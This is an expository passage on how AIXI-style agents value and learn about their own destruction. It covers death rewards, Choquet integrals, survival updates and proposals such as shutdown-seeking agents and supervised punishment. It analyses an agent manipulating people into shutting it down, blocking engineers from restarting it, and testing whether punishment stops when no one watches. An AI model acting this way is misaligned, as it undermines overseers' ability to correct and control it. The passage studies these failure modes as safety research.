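Wyeth and Hutter give a small example in which death is possible but not certain. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe. Each time the agent takes action 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before delivering the reward. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the discounts sum to 1.

An agent that always takes action 1 receives a reward of 1 at every step:

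$$V^{\pi_1}\;=\;\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot1\;=\;1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ chances of ending, which has probability $2^{-t}$:

$$V^{\pi_2}\;=\;\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2\;=\;2\cdot\frac{1/4}{1-1/4}\;=\;\frac23$$

The agent therefore prefers action 1. Taking action 2 once and then switching to action 1 would be worth 3/4, which is also less than 1.

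This preference depends on what death is worth, as three variants of the example show.

| Variant | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recursive value | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Death normalised away | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Every reward lowered by 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward of $d$ per step after death | 1 | $2(1+d)/3$ | 2 if $d>1/2$ |

Normalisation rescales the probability of the next percept from 1/2 to 1. The agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 2. If the environment does end, this agent takes action 2 at every step and receives one percept on average before it dies.

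When every reward is 2 lower, action 1 gives a reward of −1. Action 2 is worth 0 because the agent gets 0 per step whether it lives or dies. The agent is seeking the higher reward more than death, since dying doesn't reduce its reward.

In the last variant, the death state gives a reward of $d$ at every step from the one when the agent dies onward. Under action 2, the agent is alive for a discounted share $\sum_t 4^{-t}=1/3$ of the future, which leaves 2/3 for death. The value is therefore $2/3+2d/3$. It equals 1 when $d=1/2$, which makes the agent indifferent between the two actions.

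Lowering every reward by $x$ while death stays at 0 produces the same choices as leaving the rewards alone and giving the agent a reward of $x$ per step after death. The agent in the perilous environment therefore switches to action 2 as soon as the designer lowers the rewards by more than 1/2. An agent can become reckless in this way while all its rewards are still positive. If the rewards fall by 0.6, for example, the reward is 0.4 for action 1 and 1.4 for action 2, and always taking action 2 is worth about 0.47, against 0.4 for action 1.

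Raising the reward for action 2 from 2 to above 3 has a similar effect. The agent then accepts a 50% chance of death at every step, even though all its rewards are positive and death is the worst thing that can happen to it.

### Utilities for histories that stop

A death reward $d$ gives the designer only one number to set. Wyeth and Hutter propose a more general remedy, in which the designer assigns a utility $u$ to every history, whether it stops or goes on forever. The extension theorem described earlier turns the semimeasure losses into a probability measure $P$ on all these histories, so the agent can maximise an ordinary expected utility:

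$$V^\pi_{\nu,u}\;=\;\int u\,dP_{\nu^\pi}$$

Here $\nu^\pi$ is the semimeasure that results when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\nu$. In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 receives exactly $n$ percepts with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. If the utility of a stopped history is the discounted reward so far, $2(1-2^{-n})$, the expected utility is again 2/3. Adding $d\cdot2^{-n}$ to the utility of each stopped history, for the steps the agent missed, gives the variant with a death reward.

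The designer can choose other utilities. For example, an end that follows an instruction to stop could be worth as much as carrying on, while an end after an accident could be worth much less. The designer cannot make this distinction with a single death reward or by shifting the reward range. The utilities are still assigned to histories of actions and percepts, and whether they can depend on the world outside those histories is a separate question.

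Adding a constant to $u$ never changes the agent's choices, because the probabilities $P$ assigns sum to exactly 1. Adding a constant to every reward, however, changes the utility of a long history more than that of a short one, and so changes what the designer has specified about death.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1. If this happens at step $t$, the reward is $1-1/t$, without discounting. The agent gets nothing if it never takes action 1, but whenever it plans to take it, waiting one more step would earn a larger reward.

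The value of an end can cause the same problem. Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step, discounted by $2^{-t}$, and can stop for certain whenever it likes. The designer adds a fixed bonus of 10 for stopping. Stopping after $n$ steps is worth $11-2^{-n}$, which rises with $n$, so there is no best time to stop, even though never stopping is worth only 1. If the designer discounts the bonus to $10\cdot2^{-n}$, stopping after $n$ steps is worth $1+9\cdot2^{-n}$, and the best choice is to stop at once.

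Wyeth and Hutter exclude these cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous. This means that the utilities of all histories, stopped or not, that share the first $n$ steps of an infinite history must approach that infinite history's utility as $n$ grows. Events in the very distant future can therefore make hardly any difference to utility. The fixed bonus violates this condition because stopping adds 10 however late it happens.

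If $u$ is continuous, an optimal policy exists. The proof uses the compactness of the space of histories, which holds because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts. In effect, a sequence of better and better policies converges to a policy, and continuity ensures that this policy's value is the limit of the values in the sequence.

Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not always necessary. A fixed penalty of 10 for stopping also violates continuity, yet the agent in the example above still has an optimal policy, which is never to stop. But a designer who wants every death to be equally bad, whenever it comes, can't rely on Wyeth and Hutter's result.

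### Missing probability as ignorance

Assigning utilities to stopped histories makes sense only if the missing probability is the chance that the history stops. Wyeth and Hutter also give another reading, in which the history continues and the missing probability represents ignorance about how it continues.

An agent in this position needs a way to decide without a full set of probabilities. Imprecise probability represents the agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single distribution. The method suits cases in which the truth might not be among the agent's hypotheses. For a semimeasure $\nu$, Wyeth and Hutter use the set of all probability measures that assign every event at least the probability $\nu$ assigns it. Informally, each measure in the set distributes the probability missing after a history over the infinite continuations of that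 history.

Different measures in the set give a policy different expected utilities. The Choquet integral is the lowest of them, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose an action yields a total payoff of 10 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.3, and no other payoff is possible. The remaining probability of 0.2 is unassigned. The worst case assigns all of it to the payoff of 4, so the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. On the death interpretation, with death worth 0, the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2.

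The definition of the integral doesn't mention a worst case. For a non-negative payoff $f$, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu\;=\;\int_0^\infty\nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

which adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that $\nu$ guarantees for a payoff of at least $b$. In the example, a payoff of at least 4 is certain, so each level up to 4 contributes 1, for a total of 4. Each level from there to 10 contributes only 0.5, for a total of 3. The sum is again 7. For payoffs that can be negative, the definition has a second integral over the levels below 0.

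Wyeth and Hutter prove that this method reproduces the recursive value function if the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of any history gives a reward of 0 forever, which is what the recursive value function implies about death. An agent that interprets the gap as ignorance then behaves exactly like one that interprets it as death.

The two interpretations diverge when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 per step. Always taking action 2 is worth

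$$\frac13\cdot2+\frac23\cdot1\;=\;\frac43$$

which is more than the 1 that action 1 is worth. An agent that takes the gap for ignorance therefore prefers action 2. If the environment does end, this costs it a third of the value it could have had. If the environment continues and keeps paying 2 for action 2, the agent that avoids action 2 for fear of death gets only half of what was available.

### Whether the ignorance interpretation removes the effect of a shift

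If the designer adds $c$ to every reward and to every entry in the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation also improves by $c$ per step. With discounts that sum to 1, every policy's Choquet value rises by $c$, so their ranking doesn't change. The ignorance interpretation therefore removes the dependence on reward shifts.

But it introduces a dependence on the list of possible rewards, as the perilous environment shows.

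| Possible rewards | Action 1 | Action 2, gap as death | Action 2, gap as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| −1, 0 (both lowered by 2) | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −2, −1, 0 (all lowered by 2) | −1 | 0 | −4/3 |

In the last column, each shift lowers the value by 2 and leaves the preferred action the same. However, adding a reward of 0 that no action in this environment ever gives makes the agent switch from action 2 to action 1. A designer might add this reward for convenience, or for use in another environment, without expecting it to affect the agent's attitude to risk.

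The ignorance interpretation also rules out the behaviour in Theorem 8. An action after which every hypothesis predicts no further percepts gets the value of the lowest possible reward, and no policy can be worth less. Such an action can therefore tie for best but never be strictly preferred, whatever the sign of the rewards. A designer who wants the agent to accept or welcome an end has to give up this interpretation. The Choquet integral fixes the utility of a stopped history at that of its worst continuation, while the general utilities of the previous approach can take any value, so, as Wyeth and Hutter note, not all of those utilities correspond to Choquet integrals.

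The reason for an agent to respond to ignorance with pessimism is less clear. One argument is that the agent can't steer events it can't predict, so they will probably turn out worse for it than events it can steer. This supports some caution, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that their interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled form of normalisation instead. In the perilous environment, ordinary normalisation gives action 2 a value of 2, the highest of any method.

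### Which values an algorithm can approximate

No algorithm computes AIXI's values exactly, but some values are easier to approximate than others. A value is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to it. It is limit computable if the estimates converge to it but may move in both directions. In both cases, the distance between the current estimate and the true value is unknown.

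Wyeth and Hutter state that the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the semimeasure $\nu^\pi$ is lower semicomputable and the utility function is lower semicomputable, continuous and non-negative. Under the same conditions on the utility function, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the environment is. With other ways of valuing an end, the value may not be lower semicomputable, because an algorithm's estimate of the missing probability can fall as it runs more programs and finds more of the percepts they print.

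Suppose a history has probability 0.5 and the algorithm has so far found continuations with a total probability of 0.3. It provisionally treats the remaining 0.2 as the probability that the history ends. If an end has utility 10 and every continuation has utility 1, the estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3. When the algorithm later finds continuations with a further probability of 0.15, the estimate drops to 0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95. The Choquet integral gives the end the utility of the worst continuation, so moving probability from the end to an actual continuation never lowers the estimate.

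Negative rewards cause the same difficulty under the standard death interpretation, because an end worth 0 is then better than continuing. If the designer negates non-negative rewards, the estimates approach the value from above instead.

The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter had shown that, with the recursive value function and non-negative rewards, a limit-computable policy can come within any fixed margin of AIXI's optimum over an infinite horizon. With the iterative value function, they found universal machines on which this is impossible if the margin is small enough. Lower semicomputability doesn't directly improve on their positive result, but it can help to prove that AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, converges. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short introduction to his work with Hutter, Wyeth describes that work as an early conference paper without complete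 proofs. He also doesn't think it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

### An agent that prefers its own termination

Based on Theorem 8, Martin and colleagues tentatively propose giving a powerful agent negative rewards, so that it will destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so. This would act as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts a system down when it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires require the designer to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against an agent that may be clever enough to get round it. A suicidal agent would need no such condition, because it would have its own reason to stop before improving itself to superintelligence.

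The proposal still has a threshold, which depends on the rewards. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and receives −0.2 for each step of useful work, for a total of −20. It can instead spend ten steps, at −0.8 each, trying to destroy itself. With probability $p$ it succeeds and receives 0 from then on. Otherwise it goes back to work for the remaining 90 steps. The attempt is worth $-8-18(1-p)$, so the agent makes it if $p$ is above 1/3. If work gives −0.5 per step, the threshold falls to 1/15. If work gives −0.05 per step, working totals −5, and the agent never makes the attempt, even when it is sure to succeed. An agent that performs its task well, and so receives rewards close to 0, has the least reason to trigger the tripwire.

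Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe means of self-destruction is a significant design challenge. The risk arises because the value function assigns 0 to every end, whatever else that end destroys. If the agent above could destroy itself in five steps by wrecking the building, with a total reward of −4, it would prefer this to a clean shutdown with a total reward of −8. It would also have reason to stop the engineers from restarting it, since a restart would bring back the percepts and their negative rewards.

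Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop a fuller version of the idea. Their AI has shutdown as its only final goal, but obstacles prevent it from shutting down until it either completes tasks for people or acquires a dangerous capability. They think this goal is comparatively safe because an agent that reaches it can do nothing further, whereas an agent that wants a thousand paperclips might go on checking and making more after it has succeeded. An AI might instead learn to value pressing the shutdown button, and disable the button's effect so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible remedy for this problem.

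The main objection they consider comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving as badly or as frighteningly as it could. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down, for instance by first reducing the AI's computing power too far for it to manipulate anyone further. If a design fails, the AI shuts down and the designers can try again. This reply works only if the early failures are mild. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that some could be severe, such as an AI that kills many people along with itself, or one that regards every copy of itself as part of itself and tries to destroy the whole world to make sure none survives.

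Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that the agent might create other powerful systems to make sure it is shut down, or delay shutting down while it arranges favourable conditions. He sketches a proof that the approach would prevent dangerous systems, but the proof needs strong assumptions: that the designers foresee every dangerous capability, that capabilities do not jump suddenly, that the AI shuts down as soon as it can, and that people then stop building stronger systems.

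The proposal also requires a Bayesian agent to know which actions are fatal, as Theorem 8 assumes. An agent that has to learn this may expect its percepts to continue after any action, and then negative rewards give it no reason to seek an end to them.

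## Checking what survival teaches the agent about its mortality

Learning which actions are fatal is harder for AIXI than learning other facts about its environment, because an agent can update only on histories it has survived. If it takes a risk and lives, it gets a percept to learn from, but if it dies, it never receives the most informative observation. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way evidence reaches the observer limits what the evidence can be. They prove three theorems about its consequences, all of which treat missing probability as the chance of death.

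### Learning in safe and risky environments

An environment is safe if it leaves no probability missing after any history, and risky otherwise. By Theorem 9, if the true environment $\mu$ is safe, computable and among the agent's hypotheses, then the agent's estimated chance of death $L_\xi$ goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

The proof uses the standard result that the universal mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. In a safe environment, the true probabilities of the next percepts sum to 1, so the sum of the mixture's probabilities must also approach 1, and the shortfall shrinks to zero. In a safe laboratory, programs that stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the hardware, such as the one that searches for a solution to an equation, therefore eventually contribute almost nothing to the shortfall.

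Solomonoff normalisation turns a risky environment $\mu$ into a safe version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Theorem 10 shows that if the agent's hypotheses include both, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ can never rise. Including both is a mild assumption for AIXI, because normalising a computable environment in which death is never certain gives another computable environment.

To see why, suppose that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and receives percept $e$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to $e$:

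$$\frac{w_\mu(hae)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(hae)}\;=\;\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}\cdot\frac{\mu(e\mid ha)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)}\;=\;\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}\,\bigl(1-L_\mu(ha)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the chance of surviving the step according to $\mu$, which is the same for every percept. The odds fall whenever the agent survives a step that is dangerous under $\mu$, and stay the same when the step is safe under $\mu$. The algebra does not depend on $\mu$ being the true environment, so the result holds for any risky hypothesis whose safe version is also in the class.

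A risky hypothesis can still gain weight if it predicts the percepts better than most of its rivals, but its safe version gains at least as much. If the safe version takes 20 more bits to describe, the initial odds are about a million to one in favour of the risky hypothesis. The odds become equal after the agent survives 20 steps with an even chance of death at each, or about 1,380 steps with a 1 per cent chance at each.

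Theorem 11 extends the result to the whole mixture. If $\mu$ is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated chance of death goes to zero along the actual sequence of actions and percepts. Let $d_t$ be the squared difference between the predictions of $\xi$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ at step $t$. The proof bounds the expected total of these differences:

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t]\;\le\;\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}[d_t]\;\le\;K(\mu_{\text{norm}})\ln 2$$

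The first inequality holds because $\mu$ never gives a history a higher probability than $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ does. The second is Solomonoff's bound on the errors of his prediction method. An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to those of the safe version, in which no probability is missing.

Martin and colleagues state this result with probability 1 under $\mu$, which is weaker than it sounds. If an agent keeps running the same risk, it has no chance of living forever under $\mu$, so the claim about infinite histories is empty. An agent has some chance of living forever only if the risks it runs shrink quickly enough, and then the true risk goes to zero too. The second inequality is more useful because it applies to histories drawn from $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the agent always survives. Along such a history,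 the estimated chance of death goes to zero even if the true chance at every step does not.

### Ten survivals of an even chance

The perilous environment shows how quickly this happens. Each time the agent takes action 2, it has an even chance of dying. Suppose the agent considers only this environment and its safe version, and initially gives them equal weight.

| Survivals of action 2 | Chance of surviving this long in the perilous environment | Credence in the risk | Estimated chance that the next action 2 is fatal |
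|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/33 | 1/66 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 |

Each survival halves the odds that the agent is in the perilous environment, so after ten survivals the odds are 1 to 1,024. If the agent is in that environment, the true chance of death is still 1/2.

The agent's credence in the risk, $p$, determines which action it prefers. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 under both hypotheses. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the risk is real and 2 if it is not, so its expected value is

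$$p\cdot\tfrac23+(1-p)\cdot2\;=\;2-\tfrac43\,p$$

This is greater than 1 when $p$ is below 3/4. An agent that starts at 1/2 values action 2 at 4/3 and takes it immediately. Every survival then makes action 2 look better, so the agent keeps taking it until it dies.

An agent that starts with a credence of 0.9 values action 2 at 0.8 and stays with action 1. Under both hypotheses, action 1 is safe and produces the same percept, so the agent learns nothing and its credence stays at 0.9. Trying action 2 once and then returning to action 1 is worth only 0.825, so the agent has no reason to experiment. Allowing other changes of action still leaves the threshold at 3/4. If the environment is actually safe, the agent gives up half the reward it could have had.

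The cautious agent's belief is stable only while nothing forces it to take the risk. If a fault made it take action 2 twice and it survived both times, its credence would fall from 0.9 to about 0.82 and then to 0.69. It would choose action 2 from then on.

### Expecting to survive and believing oneself immortal

Theorem 11 describes only the actions the agent takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, action $a$ is always safe and returns percept $e$, while action $a'$ is a jump off a cliff that is certain to kill the agent. The agent never jumps, so its history is $aeaeae\ldots$. The true environment assigns full probability to this history, and so does a version in which jumping is harmless. (Normalisation can't produce the harmless version, because it would divide by zero after a jump, but any environment that returns some percept after a jump works.) The odds between the two hypotheses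 never change, so the agent keeps its off-sequence belief that a jump might kill it.

The agent can thus become certain that it will not die without concluding that it cannot die. The first belief requires $L_\xi(ha)$ to be close to zero for the action that the agent's policy selects, while the second, called immortalism, requires this for every available action. An agent with only the first belief still has a reason to stay away from the edge, but an immortalist agent does not.

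The example requires an agent that already considers the cliff dangerous. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and jumping, if harmless, gives 0.8 per step afterwards. The agent jumps if its credence that jumping is fatal is below 3/8. Above that, it stays on the cliff and keeps its belief. The example shows that ordinary experience need not weaken a belief in danger, but it does not show that AIXI's prior would give the agent such a belief.

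Martin and colleagues add that only an agent that takes risks and survives becomes sure that it is immortal. This seems too strong. If the perilous environment also had a cliff, surviving action 2 many times would convince the agent that action 2 is safe. But a hypothesis on which action 2 is safe and jumping is fatal would have predicted those survivals just as well as one on which everything is safe, so whether the agent believed jumping was safe would still depend on its prior and its other evidence.

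That other evidence might include seeing falling rocks shatter and other robots break at the foot of the cliff. This would rule out programs on which falls are harmless to machines, leaving mostly programs that predict the agent's body will break too. Some of these print nothing after the impact, and others keep printing percepts. As with the anvil, their relative probabilities depend on the prior. Without ever jumping, the agent may therefore become almost certain that a jump would be fatal, or it may know exactly what would happen to its body and still expect its percepts to continue.

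### Whether the update is a mistake

An agent that survives in the perilous environment wrongly becomes confident that it is safe, but survivors' beliefs are, overall, as accurate as their evidence allows. Suppose that 2,048 copies of the agent each take action 2 ten times, half of them in the perilous environment and half in its safe version. All 1,024 copies in the safe version survive, along with an average of one in the perilous environment. Each survivor has a credence of 1/1,025 that it is in danger, which matches the proportion of survivors that are in danger, about one in 1,025.

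An engineer who started with the same even odds and watched one copy survive ten times would reach the same credence. If the copy died, the engineer would become certain of the risk. The engineer's credence therefore stays at 1/2 when averaged over both outcomes. The agent has no credence after it dies, so its credence can only fall.

Some researchers think survival should count for less than this. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the historical record is a reliable guide. On his view, what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't easily have had different evidence.

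Thomas thinks the opposing view is appealing because of cases like Sarah's. She fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so she catches only large fish, and her catch is little evidence about whether the pond contains small ones. But this is because the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. An agent's survival is like the designed net, because whether the agent is still receiving percepts depends on how dangerous its environment is.

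The same dispute arises over a prisoner who survives a firing squad. If the prisoner treats being alive as background information, every hypothesis about the squad gives survival a probability of 1, so survival is evidence for none of them. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) rejects this treatment and attributes it to confusion about what belongs in the background. Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* also rejects a related objection to the argument that the universe's physical constants are evidence of design. AIXI's formula avoids the mistake by using the probability of the whole percept sequence, including the probability that each percept arrived at all.

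Thomas concedes that his conclusion depends on the disputed question of whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after learning which person they are. AIXI's update doesn't raise this question, because its hypotheses are only about what follows from its own actions. So the case for the update is stronger for AIXI than for human survivors.

Any mistake is in the prior. With even odds, action 2 is a good bet by the agent's own standards, and the copies that take it average 4/3, compared with 1 for those that avoid it. If nearly all the copies were in the perilous environment, the same prior would lead nearly all of them to do worse than they could have, and no survivor's experience would correct that prior.

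### What the agent can learn from narrow escapes

An agent may also survive accidents that could have killed it. Thomas models this with supervolcanoes. Before each human generation, an eruption occurs with probability $P$, and life survives each eruption with probability $Q$. Jack, who lives many generations later, knows $Q$ and wants to estimate $P$ from the geological record.

Suppose $P=1/2$ and $Q=1/10$. Each generation then has a 0.05 chance of an eruption that life survives and a 0.5 chance of no eruption. Given that life has survived, eruptions appear in about $0.05/0.55=1/11$ of past generations, so the true rate is 5.5 times the recorded one. Ćirković and his co-authors use this figure in their argument, although Thomas finds their exact position unclear.

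He replies that Jack doesn't know the true rate and has to infer it from the record. If the recorded rate is 1/11, Jack should estimate $P$ at about 1/11, because a much higher rate would probably have ended life long before. For example, a record of one eruption in 11 generations is about 72 times more probable if $P=1/11$ than if $P=1/2$. Jack knows $Q$, and it is the same on both hypotheses, so it cancels out of this comparison.

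AIXI is worse off than Jack because it isn't told how often accidents kill. If its hypotheses include the environment with $P=1/2$ and $Q=1/10$, they also include the normalised version, in which eruptions occur at a rate of 1/11 and are never fatal. Surviving an eruption has probability 0.05 on the dangerous hypothesis and 1/11 on the safe one, while a quiet generation has probability 0.5 on the dangerous hypothesis and 10/11 on the safe one. Both ratios are 0.55, so each survived generation multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.55, whether or not there was an eruption. The agent can learn how often accidents happen, but it cannot learn from its own escapes that such accidents are usually fatal.

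A designer could try to protect the agent by making it treat survival as background information. In the perilous environment, the two hypotheses would then give every percept the same probability, so the odds between them would never change. If a fault forced a cautious agent to take action 2, the agent would go back to action 1 afterwards. But it would also go back after surviving action 2 a thousand times, when the evidence for safety was overwhelming. An agent that started with even odds would still take action 2 every time, so the change would protect only agents whose priors were already cautious.

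## Teaching the agent to avoid destruction through rewards, training or the prior

The agent never learns from surviving that an accident would be fatal, so a designer who keeps AIXI's structure has to teach it this another way. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests punishing the agent as it approaches danger, damaging it mildly under supervision, deleting hypotheses that predict reward after death, and starting its life in an artificial hell. Rob objects to each suggestion. The designer can also choose a prior that makes the agent cautious from the start.

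### Punishing the approach to danger

Hutter suggests that a person watch AIXI and press a button to reward it. Xia adds punishment, so the engineers lower the agent's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil. If it plays near a volcano, they reward each step away from the rim. The agent only has to predict that lifting anvils brings low reward, so it doesn't have to understand death. Solomonoff's method generalises well, so Xia expects an agent that has met eight dangers to recognise the ninth.

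In the laboratory example, the agent values dropping the anvil at 53 and leaving it alone at 50. If lifting the anvil brings punishments totalling 4, the value of dropping it falls to 49, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent expects the same rewards after the blow as it did before the training, so the training has changed its behaviour without correcting its belief.

Rob's first objection is that the agent learns what the programmers think is deadly. It predicts button presses, so when it meets a danger the programmers wouldn't notice, it expects no press and has no reason to avoid the danger. Better prediction doesn't help, because if the programmers have never worried about a solvent that eats through the chip's insulation, an accurate agent will predict that they won't press the button.

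The second objection is that small, temporary punishments don't teach the agent how bad a permanent loss is. A punishment of 4 is enough to outweigh an expected gain of 3. But suppose the agent came to think it had an even chance of earning the maximum reward of 1 per step after the blow, and would otherwise earn the usual 0.5. Over 100 steps, it would expect to earn 75 by dropping the anvil, before punishment, and 50 by working. The engineers would then need a punishment above 25. To deter the agent whatever reward it expected after the blow, they would need a punishment of 50, because the most it could earn in 100 steps is 100.

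Xia proposes punishments that grow without limit towards the cliff edge, but soon withdraws the idea. Unbounded payoffs under a universal prior lead to "Pascal's mugging", in which tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine every decision. A very large but bounded punishment avoids this, but Rob thinks it would have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still hope for, and avoiding it might dominate everything the agent does. For example, if walking past the anvil carries a 2 per cent chance of setting off a punishment of 50, the expected punishment cancels out the reward from two steps of work. The agent's job may also require it to work near the danger. Engineers can keep an agent that cures cancer away from cliffs, but an agent that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal.

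Rob's third objection concerns supervision. The agent notices that someone's hand moves towards the button before every punishment, and suspects that without the hand there would be no punishment. Let $p$ be its credence in this. When nobody is around, it can lift the anvil part of the way as a test. If punishment comes anyway, the test costs, say, 1. If none comes, the agent can go on to drop the anvil for its expected gain of 3. The test is therefore worth

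$$3p-(1-p)\;=\;4p-1$$

which is positive if $p$ is above 1/4. Supervised training can't lower $p$, because both explanations fit every supervised trial. The test would also give the agent a correct answer, that nobody punishes it when it is alone, and it would then destroy itself.

Bensinger showed drafts to three AIXI researchers and published their replies anonymously. One expects control by reward to work at first but says it might be very hard to maintain over long periods. This researcher adds that AIXI, unlike a human teenager, explores no more than is strictly rational, so controlling it might be easier than parenting. The calculation above partly supports this, since an agent with $p$ below 1/4 never runs the test. The same researcher also suggests a pessimistic variant of AIXI, which should be easy to control but might need pushing before it did anything.

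### The comparison with children

Cyan, the commenter who defended AIXI's ability to represent a world without itself, pointed out that his children would long ago have been injured or killed by this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched them. The first specialist similarly said that any learner may drop an anvil on itself before it learns that this is bad, and that adults protect children with punishment and some deception.

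Bensinger agrees about the children, but he distinguishes errors that come from too little data from errors that come from a biased prior. A child who has never seen an accident lacks data, but can later see an animal or another person die and draw a conclusion about itself. Bensinger says AIXI can't do this because it doesn't regard itself as one of the agents it observes.

Another commenter, Peterdjones, thought complete prevention was unnecessary because a suicidal AIXI only wastes money, and because pain is enough to keep most people from killing themselves through stupidity. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving, and that an AI dependent on constant human supervision would have trouble outperforming its supervisors.

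Later theoretical work treats supervision as a problem in its own right. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes asking for help as the most common approach to irreversible costs, but adds that the agent needs some way to decide when to ask. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent never sees the probability of catastrophe and learns only from a mentor, who tells it what the mentor would do. Its chance of getting through $T$ steps is

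$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A low average risk is not enough here. With a 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps, the chance of survival is about $10^{-44}$. The 2024 paper therefore guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, where earlier results implied this only for the average.

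This approach accounts for permanent loss, and it gives the agent no punishments to test, because the mentor's answers are its only feedback. Rob's first objection still applies. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so a danger the mentor doesn't know about can destroy them both.

### Mild damage under supervision

Xia's second remedy is to let the agent experience damage it can survive. The engineers might hold a magnet to one of its fuses and let it see its right arm slow down. A scanner could also report the state of each transistor as part of the agent's percepts. Xia expects that after enough of these lessons the agent will have a correct model of its own hardware, and the engineers can then release it.

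The first specialist sees no difficulty in principle, since AIXI's hypotheses already cover damage that gives one action the effect of another. Rob replies that however well AIXI predicts the readings from its memory cells, it still assumes that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories. It can't easily learn otherwise from experience, because damage to its recent memories may erase what it learned. Xia would punish the agent for getting close to such damage, but this is the first remedy again, with the same problems.

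Mild damage could still teach the agent a useful rule. Suppose that 10, 20 and 30 per cent damage make the same percentages of its commands fail. A short rule then predicts that total damage will make all of them fail. If the agent has to work for its rewards, it expects none after total damage and so avoids the anvil. But if the engineers give it a reward of 0.5 per step whatever it does, losing control doesn't reduce its reward.

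Rob doubts that the agent would extend the rule this way. Some people believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that complete damage frees it, and AIXI might similarly expect to move objects by telepathy once its clumsy body was destroyed. The example shows that such a belief is possible, but not that it is likely, since a program that reverses the rule at 100 per cent damage seems to need extra instructions.

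### Losing one body out of several

The commenter itaibn0 proposed an agent that runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. When something destroys a machine, the agent can no longer observe or act in that location. It experiences the destruction of part of itself, but survives and can learn from it.

Suppose each of four machines earns 0.25 per step. When the agent loses two of them, their camera feeds go blank and its reward falls from 1 to 0.5. The shortest rule that fits is probably that a destroyed machine shows nothing and earns nothing. If the last machine is destroyed, this rule predicts blank percepts and a reward of 0 forever. A program that predicts further rewards needs an exception for the last machine, so Rob's argument from complexity now favours caution. The agent may still expect blank percepts rather than no percepts at all, but as with the death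 state, this doesn't affect its decisions.

Another commenter, lmm, objected that the agent would only learn that certain buildings make cities visible to it, and asked why it should care about losing them. Itaibn0 answered that if losing machines didn't set back the agent's goals, even an agent that understood its physical nature would have no reason to protect them. This seems right for an agent that values only reward. Itaibn0 acknowledged a gap in the design. If someone cuts the cables between the machines, the agent splits into several, and it isn't clear what it would learn.

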